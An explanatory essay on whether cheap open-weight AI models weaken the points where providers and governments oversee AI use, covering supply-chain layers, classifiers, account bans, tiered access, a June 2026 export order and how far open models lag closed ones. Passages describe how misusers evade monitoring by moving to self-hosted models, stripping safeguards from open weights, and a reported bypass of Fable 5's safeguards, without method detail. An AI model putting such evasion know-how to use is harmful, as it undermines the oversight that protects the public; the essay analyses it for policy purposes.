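# Does the commoditization of AI models erode the chokepoints for oversight?

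## What an oversight chokepoint is and how commoditization could erode it

Commoditization happens when competing products become interchangeable, so buyers choose mainly on price. Drivers choosing between two filling stations, for example, rarely care which refinery supplied the petrol, and go to the cheaper one. If one station started asking customers what they planned to do with the fuel, some would go to the other station instead.

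An oversight chokepoint is a point that much activity must pass through, where a few parties can observe it, set conditions on it or refuse it. Airline check-in is an example, because few people can cross an ocean without an airline. The law requires airlines to keep passenger records, verify identities and deny boarding for specified violations. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) cites this arrangement as a precedent for AI regulation.

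AI has a chokepoint of the same kind. Most people who use a strong language model use a closed one, whose weights (the numbers that training produces and that turn a request into an answer) stay with the developer. The developer sells access through an application programming interface, or API, which makes it an API provider. Every request passes through its machines, so it can read the request, decline it, or close the account. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run or modify it, subject to a licence, so requests need not pass through the developer. If open-weight models become cheap and close substitutes for closed ones, customers can switch to them to avoid being watched or simply to save money.

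### The layers between a chip factory and a user

API providers are one layer of several, and each layer has its own kind of visibility.

The AI supply chain has the fewest suppliers at its start. According to the think tank MacroPolo, the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes the processor wafers and packages them with memory from three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that four American chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) use 80 to 85% of the advanced packaging. A chip seller knows who is buying and can refuse the sale, or a government can block it. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before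 new US export controls nearly closed that market. But once a chip is installed, the seller ordinarily can't see what it computes.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Heim and colleagues, a data-centre operator has billing information and basic technical data on how the machines a customer rents are running. That is probably enough to tell training from inference (running a finished model) and to measure how much computation a job used. The operator can't establish finer details, such as which data went into training, without access to the customer's own code and data. It can refuse a customer only bluntly, by cutting off their computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very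 little of the hardware they use, so even the leading developers are exposed to this.

There are also few developers of closed models. That explorer covers five frontier developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), an economic model of the market, counts only three major sellers to enterprises as of April 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Oversight can be more detailed at this layer than at the others, because the provider receives each request as text attached to an account and can refuse one request without dropping the customer.

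Open-weight models add a layer that closed ones do not have, the weight repository. The big general ones are Hugging Face, GitHub and China's ModelScope. They host many models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 mainline open models and found that cumulative downloads of Chinese models had passed those of American ones by August 2025. A repository's operator can see uploads, count downloads and remove models. In its first terms of service, reproduced in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), Hugging Face reserved the right to remove content "at any time, at our sole discretion". Once a model has been downloaded, the operator cannot see how it is used and has no further role. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that restrictions on an original model are often lost when someone uploads a modified version.

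Someone still has to run the weights, and an inference host is a company that runs models made by others and sells access to them. There are many more firms at this level. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to inference hosts and API providers, listed more than 80 providers in August 2026, according to Contrary Research's *OpenRouter* (2026). A host receives requests much as an API provider does, so in principle it can inspect and refuse them in the same way. Its refusal does less to stop a user, because another host may sell the same model. Hosts running identical weights are still not fully interchangeable. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) measured live hosts and found that the same model can differ between them in quality, speed, availability and price.

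The last layer is the application that a person opens, such as a chatbot, coding tool or office assistant. A great many companies make applications, and each can see its own users and turn them away. Fewer companies control the channels that bring applications to users. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, points out that app stores, office software and phones belong largely to big incumbents, which can favour their own models there.

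A user can also avoid most of this by self-hosting, which means running a model on hardware they own or rent. A cloud company that rents out the hardware still sees a bill and a workload, but nobody else sees what a user runs on their own hardware.

### What publishing weights hands over

A developer can keep a model secret, give everything away, or choose something in between. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven options, and the table lists each with the party who can still refuse a particular use.

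| Release option | What outsiders get | Who can still refuse a use |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | The developer, who alone can use the model |
| Hosted access (Midjourney v7) | An app or website | The developer, request by request |
| API access (Claude 4) | The ability to send requests from their own software | The developer, request by request |
| API access with fine-tuning (GPT-5) | The ability to adapt the model as well, through the developer's service | The developer, for requests and for adaptations |
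| Open weights (Llama 4, DeepSeek R1) | The model itself, to run and change | Whoever runs the hardware; the developer only through the licence |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions (BLOOM) | The model and the means of making it | The same, with licence terms that limit use |
| Fully open | All of that, without restrictions on use | Whoever runs the hardware |

The important change comes between the fourth and fifth rows, where the developer loses its technical means of refusal and has only a legal document. That document works on companies that fear lawsuits, but less well on anonymous criminals.

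Publishing weights therefore lets anyone who downloads them run the model, retrain it, and remove the developer's safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the protective tools that developers ship with open weights as trivial for a user to disable. Publication is also permanent. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can patch or withdraw it the same day. Bengio and colleagues note that a repository can delist an open model, which deters many casual users, but that anyone who already has a copy keeps it.

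Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, object to calling models "open" or "closed". They break an AI system into eight components, each of which can be more or less open: weights, computing hardware, data, source code, system prompts (the standing instructions a service gives its model), operational control and records, the application layer and the people involved. A developer who publishes weights doesn't provide the hardware needed to run them at scale, and usually doesn't release the training data either. Operational control and records matter most for oversight, because somebody still operates the model and could keep logs. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, distinguishes the developer who trains a model, the deployer who serves it and the user who sends requests. An API provider is both developer and deployer. When weights are open, someone other than the developer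 can deploy the model, and that deployer is then the one able to monitor its use.

However, outsiders can test an open-weight model for flaws without the developer's permission. This is also a form of oversight, but it covers the model rather than the people using it.

### Four links

The claim that commoditization erodes the chokepoint is really four claims in a row:

1. Substitutes for the watched models become good enough.
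2. Buyers move to them.
3. The substitutes run where nobody monitors.
4. Harmful use moves too.

Open-weight models are catching up with closed ones. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed models. People often use this to argue that commoditization erodes the chokepoint, but that also depends on which tasks the open models can do well enough. A model that is a year behind may summarize invoices well and still fail at the hardest security work. Closed providers would then lose the invoice work but still see the requests that worry people most. Developers can also stop publishing their models' weights. Nobel and colleagues quote Meta's chief executive, long an advocate of openness, writing in 2025 that the company must be "careful about what we choose to open source".

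Buyers do not always switch when good substitutes exist. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cites research in which closed models kept about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, although open models were often cheaper. Brookings attributes this to lock-in, since software that depends on one provider's features is costly and risky to move. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) treats developers who shop on OpenRouter as the buyers most sensitive to price and capability, and predicts that enterprises with tested integrations will migrate more slowly.

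Those who do move may still end up with a host who checks requests. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes how a cloud company that serves models could do this with an automated system that keeps and inspects logs only when a precise filter flags likely misuse. The paper also describes major hurdles, including privacy law. Still, an open-weight model is easier to oversee on a large company's servers than on someone's own hardware.

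Some invented numbers show how much this matters. The monitored share is the fraction of use that passes through a party that checks it for misuse and can act. If closed providers handle 80% of use and check all of it, and half of the remaining 20% runs on hosts that also check, the monitored share is 80 + 10 = 90%. If the closed providers' part falls to 50% and still only half of the rest is checked, the monitored share drops to 50 + 25 = 75%. But if every host checks, and only self-hosted use, at 10% of the total, goes unchecked, the monitored share is 50 + 40 = 90%, the same as before the closed providers lost three-eighths of their business.

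However, the monitored share is an average, and people with harmful aims are not typical customers. For them, the important factor is displacement, in which a user who is refused or monitored moves to a route without refusals or monitoring. Displacement does not always happen. Many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, as Bengio and colleagues observe, and some will keep using whatever app is on their phone. But displacement can also happen long before the market shifts. Nobel and colleagues give the example of WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and phishing emails that criminals built on GPT-J, an early open model that was clearly weaker than the best closed ones. The order of the links therefore fits ordinary business use better than crime, because a determined misuser needs only one adequate model and one unmonitored place to run it, and does not have to wait for the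 banks and insurers to switch.

Falling margins are a separate pressure from open weights. A provider's gross margin is the share of its revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. A price war among closed providers could shrink it even if no open-weight model existed. Every request would still pass through a company able to check it, but that company would have less money for checking and more reason to keep a suspicious customer. Open weights let customers leave those companies altogether, which could happen even while margins stayed healthy. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) treats the two separately in a formal model. When customers can switch providers without any friction, providers bid prices down until they earn nothing from serving clients, and they leave the market. The arrival of an open-weight model improves the alternative that clients can fall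 back on but leaves safety investment unchanged. That result assumes that the open model behaves just like the provider's own, and it concerns spending on safety rather than who sees the requests, so it is not evidence that open weights leave monitoring intact.

### Three views of the chokepoint

Whether erosion would be bad news depends on what one thinks the chokepoint is for.

Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is among those who fear losing control points. In *The Closing Window*, he considers whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided they had to. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips, which are hard to hide. Running the finished model takes only a few, and the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett therefore considers the release of a catastrophically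 dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, and concludes that it would be easier never to train one. He does not consider today's models that dangerous, and his plan would let people keep running them.

Others see the bottleneck itself as the danger. Brookings proposes a rule for AI policy, "Prevent bottlenecks and promote diffusion", and Corrigan uses the word "chokepoint" for four places where incumbents can squeeze competitors, one of which is access to models. A provider that can cut off a fraudster can also cut off a start-up that competes with it. Outsiders may struggle to tell which has happened. Another 2026 paper titled *The Inference Bottleneck*, this one on antitrust law, notes that a provider can plausibly attribute unequal treatment to capacity, safety or abuse prevention. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) extends the complaint to governments as customers. A ministry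 that relies on a closed model depends on the vendor's decisions about what the model will do, and those decisions can change. On this view a usage policy is a supply risk, and open weights are attractive because no vendor enforces one. The objection has force, but open weights also free everyone else from the vendor's policy, so the misuse problem remains.

A third group expects control to move to another layer. Heim and colleagues would give companies that own data centres legal duties to keep records, verify customers and enforce rules. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes chips with built-in verification, and argues that restricting access to open models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. Monitoring chips or data centres can show how much computation a customer uses, but that is a poor guide to whether a short request concerns a school essay or a nerve agent.

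Ansari would put the controls at the point of use, and rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting models while they run. The technology behind fifteen of them is already in commercial production. But the ratings assume a cooperative deployer and a user of low to medium capability. Ansari judged none of the twenty adequate against a state-level deployer. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can also remove the controls inside it, which leaves only those that a platform applies from outside.

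## What API providers can see and refuse

An API provider's oversight starts before the first request. A customer opens an account, accepts the usage policy (a list of prohibited uses) and, for paid services, supplies a payment method. The provider then has an email address, a billing record and an IP address, which can help it notice when several accounts belong to one person.

These records are poor evidence of who that person is. OpenAI does not offer its models in China, yet its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated there, run by people who had disguised their location. In the same month, Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time.

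### From a flagged request to a ban

Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check users' requests and the model's answers for prohibited activity and can block a reply. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a search for security holes, which an attacker or a defender might want. They also block a band of requests that are probably innocent, which Anthropic calls a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. When they block a request, the user gets a notice and a less capable model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

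A provider can't rely on a classifier alone to decide whom to ban, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it will flag 99 harmful ones and about 10,000 innocent ones. Blocking all the flagged requests may be tolerable, but closing an account over a single flag would not be. The provider therefore has to look at how the account is used over time, and in serious cases a person has to read the record.

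Investigators sometimes learn a lot this way. One of the Chinese groups uploaded a document describing its strategy for influencing public opinion and building social media accounts that the platforms would not detect. In October 2026 OpenAI banned a Russian group that ran a front "think tank" in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), its members mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them making campaign content with it. Much of the operation happened elsewhere. This limit applies to providers generally. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that one actor may use different AI models at different stages of its work, and each provider sees only its own part.

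Account bans are common. Anthropic (2025) reported closing 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025. No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, a page that collects companies' enforcement statistics, puts Anthropic's total for the second half at 1.45 million. These totals cover any breach of the usage policy, so we can infer little from them about how many of the users were dangerous.

After banning a user, a provider may pass on what it knows. OpenAI told the relevant authorities about the Russian group, and about an Iranian one that had placed almost 100 articles under fake bylines. Anthropic shares attackers' methods and technical traces with partners in government and industry, and in the first half of 2025 it sent 613 pieces of content to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation reports. Governments can also request information. Anthropic explains that US agencies can use national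 security letters to obtain limited information about a user's identity, and surveillance law to obtain the content of conversations. It reports the number of these demands only as a range and after a year's delay; for 2024 the range was 0 to 99.

### Access for vetted customers

Classifiers work badly when attackers and defenders make the same requests. For example, fixing a bank's software and breaking into it both start with finding vulnerabilities. Tiered access addresses this problem by basing permissions on who the customer is. The provider offers the general public a restricted version and reserves the strongest functions for organizations it has vetted.

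Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on the same day, and they are the same underlying model. Fable went to everyone, behind the classifiers described above. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and only partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity, could use it. The separate Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals continue work that could serve either attack or defence. When Anthropic announced version 5.2 in November 2026, it invited organizations in biomedical research, as well as cybersecurity, to apply for Mythos.

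OpenAI reached the same arrangement a few months later. *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools and access can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra widely on 3 September with stronger protections (*Safety overview*, 2026), but restricted its most powerful cyber tools. It also has a programme for defenders, Daybreak, which it expanded in August (OpenAI *Security* news page).

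Tiered access works only if the developer keeps the weights private. A developer who publishes a model's weights can still sell a restricted service, but everyone who downloads the model gets the top tier of access.

### What the provider cannot see

Some business customers have contracts under which the provider keeps no record of their requests after answering them. Hospitals and law firms have good reason to want this. A classifier can still stop a request as it arrives, but some of Anthropic's defences for Fable 5 work by searching past use for patterns of misuse, and without stored requests there is little to search. An investigator who receives a warning about such a customer weeks later may have no record of the customer's requests to examine.

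Resale also makes it harder for developers to see misuse. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude models through their own clouds, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* distinguishes a version on Google Cloud that Anthropic manages from one that Google manages. Where the cloud company runs the service and holds the customer's account, it is better placed than the developer to notice misuse. Anthropic's published enforcement work mostly concerns its own services. For instance, its scanning for known child abuse images covers what it calls first-party services. Similarly, when a firm builds a chatbot on the API, the provider sees the text of the requests, but they may all arrive under the firm's account, and only the firm knows which of its users wrote them.

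A cloud company can still run its own checks, and an app maker can still ban its own users. But a suspicious pattern may be spread across two or three companies, none of which sees enough of it to act.

### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), written by Anthropic staff, is the most detailed public account of what a provider finds. It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarized what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. This produced 13,873 observations across 482 techniques. Writing malware was the most common use, found in 560 accounts. Only 54 used Claude for lateral movement, which means working from one machine to others inside a network the attacker has already entered.

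They also gave each account a risk score out of 100, with up to 35 points for the threat the person poses, including intent and skill, up to 35 for how far the model could help with the requested harm and how easily the interface allows automation, and up to 30 for the actual or potential damage. The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 scored highest. It used about 30 techniques, no more than many medium-risk accounts, but had built software that let Claude carry out long stretches of the attack by itself.

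The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers are getting more out of AI, and it may well be one, but they concede that better detection may have contributed. Another invented example shows how much it could. Suppose 500 higher-risk and 500 low-risk attackers are active in each half-year. If the provider catches 100 of the higher-risk attackers and 200 of the low-risk ones, the higher-risk share of its bans is 33%. If better tools then let it catch 255 higher-risk attackers and still 200 low-risk ones, the share rises to 56%, even though the attackers have not changed.

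As further evidence, Guru and colleagues report that between the two halves, use of Claude to find valid accounts inside a compromised system rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. This fits a shift from breaking into systems towards working inside them. But the figures come from the same banned accounts, so a change in whom Anthropic catches could also explain them.

The study can't yield a detection rate either. A detection rate is the share of all malicious accounts that were caught, and nobody knows how many Anthropic missed. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) calls the 832 accounts "just a subset" of those banned in the period, picked because investigators had enough detail to map their techniques. They equal about one for every 2,500 accounts that Anthropic banned for any reason in 2025. People who told Claude a lot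 about their plans were more likely to be included than people who were careful. The scores are also based on activity in Claude.ai, Claude Code and Anthropic's own API, and the study doesn't mention use through other companies' clouds.

The study does establish that providers at the chokepoint catch real attackers, some of them serious, and see closely how they work. A company that publishes weights learns none of this from the people who run its model on their own machines.

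Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have published a comparable count for 2026. OpenAI counts networks, each of which may involve many accounts, and OpenAI (2025) put the total at over 40 since February 2024. Its 2026 reports are case studies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, includes a group of scammers who posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia, and the June and October reports cover two clusters each. In February, Google (2026) described disabling accounts linked to malicious use of its Gemini models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from May, draws partly on Gemini and partly on the work of Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Mandiant's work lets Google see some attacks made with other companies' models, but it also makes Google's findings even harder to compare with Anthropic's.

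### The June 2026 shutdown

A government can use the chokepoint too. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals, it switched both models off for everyone.

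The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. It tested other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese lab Moonshot, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

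The order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

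Both grounds were weak. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the department said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now. Mayer Brown finds a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, given the models' reported abilities, but no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreigner in every country. A customer with staff in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

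On 26 June the department sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners from the rule on Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored the model to a group of US organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June the department told Anthropic in a third letter that a licence was "no longer required" for either model (quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

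A single letter to Anthropic ended every customer's access to what may have been the world's strongest coding model, including for those who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. So a developer can withdraw a model even from users it cannot identify. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same letter would have stopped the company's own service, but all downloaded copies would have kept running.

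Customers could still go elsewhere, and traffic on the marketplace OpenRouter gives some evidence of where they went. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, tallied that traffic before and during the shutdown. The table gives shares of all tokens (units of text) that customers sent to models there.

| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
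| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |

The post concludes that GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, took most of the share Anthropic lost. That's possible, but the figures support it only weakly. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 17 June, at a tenth of Fable 5's price, and a cheap new model would have gained users in any month. GLM also gained more than twice as much share as Anthropic lost. The post puts GLM's starting share at zero, which looks wrong, because its own daily figures show an older GLM model handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or nearly 2% of traffic. Anthropic's share at the end of the month was only 1.5 points lower than in the week before Fable 5 came out.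 Its older models stayed available throughout, so customers who lost Fable 5 could switch to another Claude model.

OpenRouter's customers were already used to Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese companies made the four most-used models on the platform in the week before the 16 June article. A bank that had spent a year building around Claude would have switched more slowly, if at all. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, too short a time for many firms to depend on it. The tally therefore can't show how customers would respond to the shutdown of a model they had relied on for a year.

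### What it costs to rely on providers

Safeguards with a wide safety margin can also block defenders' legitimate work. When OpenAI limited Astra's strongest cyber tools, it acknowledged that this would stop some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic argues that a wide margin let it offer the model's other abilities to everyone, and that vetted defenders can use Mythos. It has announced that it will extend Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries. This addresses the problem for power companies and large software makers, but it does less for a volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of free software, or for a small hospital's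 only IT worker, who may never apply or may not qualify. Vetted defenders can also lose access by government order, since the June order cut off Mythos as well as Fable.

The order's secrecy also drew criticism. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, published while the models were off, noted that the government had released neither the order nor its reasons, and that outsiders could not tell why it had singled out Anthropic. Some observers suspected a grudge, because the Department of War had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that developers and customers were worried about how readily the government might intervene again. On the day the government partly relaxed the order, another developer said it was limiting a new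 release to trusted partners at the government's request.

The government had reason to act quickly, and perhaps to stay silent for a few days, because a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws may do damage before public rule-making has properly begun, and officials may be unable to explain the danger without publicizing it. Those reasons do less to justify an order that covered every foreigner worldwide and ended without a published standard for the next case. According to Just Security, the department may have little choice but to keep issuing private, one-off orders unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules. Anthropic wants such rules written into law and applied equally to all frontier developers. That would help, though one would expect the company that was singled out to ask for it.

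Providers hold a good deal of unaccountable power. A provider writes the usage policy, decides who has broken it and hears the appeal. Anthropic received 35,000 appeals in the first half of 2025 and reversed 1,000 bans, or about 3% of those appealed. In the second half it reversed 1,700 out of 52,000, again about 3%. The low rate might mean that the bans were nearly always right or that reviewers rarely contradict their colleagues, and the totals don't show which. Providers can also have conflicts of interest. OpenAI's own reputation and business were at stake when it banned two Chinese groups in June. One had criticized American data centres, and OpenAI linked the other to a network spreading false claims about a leak of ChatGPT data. OpenAI had good grounds for the bans, since these were covert operations with fake identities, and it published examples.

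Publishing more is one remedy. European law already requires Anthropic to report on its enforcement, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes its automatic detection and the system for user reports. Competition is another remedy, because a customer banned unfairly by one provider can go to a rival, but it also weakens oversight because customers banned for good reason can do the same.

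Common standards among providers would have the opposite effect. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating how serious a bypass of a model's safeguards is. It would score each bypass on how much capability the user gains over existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily others could find the technique. By Anthropic's account, June's bypass would score low on capability gained because weaker models could do the same thing. A shared scale might have given the government a reason to wait. It would also make the large providers' refusals more alike, so a wrongly refused customer would have fewer closed models to turn to and a stronger reason to try an open-weight one.

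## How quickly open-weight models catch up

If every closed provider refuses a customer, the customer can download an open-weight model instead, but the best one will usually be some months behind the best closed models. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a given level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. During this lag, anyone who wants the capability has to get it from a company that can refuse. Defenders also get a head start, because they can use the closed model to fix their systems before attackers have an unmonitored equivalent.

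### Computing a lag

One way to measure an open-weight model's lag is to count the days since a closed model first scored at least as well on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026. K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier, around 1 September. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model.

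The lag is only 52 days if counted to 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro. But the November date is the right one for oversight, because Moonshot could still refuse requests until then.

The lag grows by a day every day and drops when someone publishes a better open-weight model, so it tends to be at its shortest when measured at release. Raschka's release-day figures include 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

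All these figures give the age of the closed model that open-weight ones have just matched, so we can't infer from them how long today's best closed model will stay ahead. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the same index in December, and nobody knows when an open-weight model will match that score.

### Two months or eight

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared models using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model then available and measured the time since the best closed model was last not significantly better.

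That figure depends on a generous rule for ties. Scores on the index are uncertain. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, for example, but its uncertainty range of 148 to 159 includes GPT-5.5's score of 158. Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results many times and counted an open model as tied if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. If it had required a higher score outright, the average would have been six months.

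Even six months may be too low, because open-weight models lag further behind on private benchmarks, whose questions are not published. In one comparison, the lag was 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on eight private ones. Epoch AI thinks developers of open-weight models may train harder for the public benchmarks. Part of the difference may also come from the testing. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open-weight models on outside hosts that promise not to store requests, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

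The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) avoided that problem when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026. It ran the weights on cloud machines it controlled and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check its setup. CAISI still found the model about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

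CAISI's method comes from school testing, where examiners estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI rescales ability so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

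Most of the difference came from the harder tests. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, so that test barely separates them. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. DeepSeek could choose which results to publish after seeing them, whereas CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, so CAISI's figure deserves more weight. But that figure counts five domains equally, including mathematics and natural science, and few users divide their work that way.

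The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which used two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, each requiring a specific skill such as reverse engineering. The second is a group of simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end without help. One of these, a corporate network of about 20 machines, takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The open-weight models did relatively better on the short tasks. GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on those tasks, but on the corporate network it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few networks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track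 of a long task.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) agrees with AISI's shorter figure for cyber skills but finds a longer lag overall. The web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds much shorter lags using Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which is separate from its Progress Index. The table compares the results for the same two models.

| Measured by | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
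|---|---|---|
| The developer's chosen benchmarks | About 2 months | 2 months or less, on coding |
| Intelligence Index (*How far behind is open-source AI?*) | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | 5 months | 4 months |
| Network attacks (AISI) | More than 7 months | Just under 7 months |
| Cyber benchmarks (CAISI) | – | 4 months |
| All five or four domains (CAISI; CAISI) | 8 months | 6 months |

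AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, so its results may understate what a cheap model can do for someone on a fixed budget. On tasks that both solved every time, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker with the cheaper model can afford many more attempts, although more attempts don't help with a task the model can never do.

### Is the lag shrinking?

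Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that open-weight models are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that the time open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each era roughly halved from one era to the next. GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in March 2023, kept its lead for nearly 17 months. OpenAI's o1-preview, which began the era of models that reason at length before answering, kept its lead for 8.5 months, and Claude Opus 4.5, their starting point for models that work as agents, for 4.8 months.

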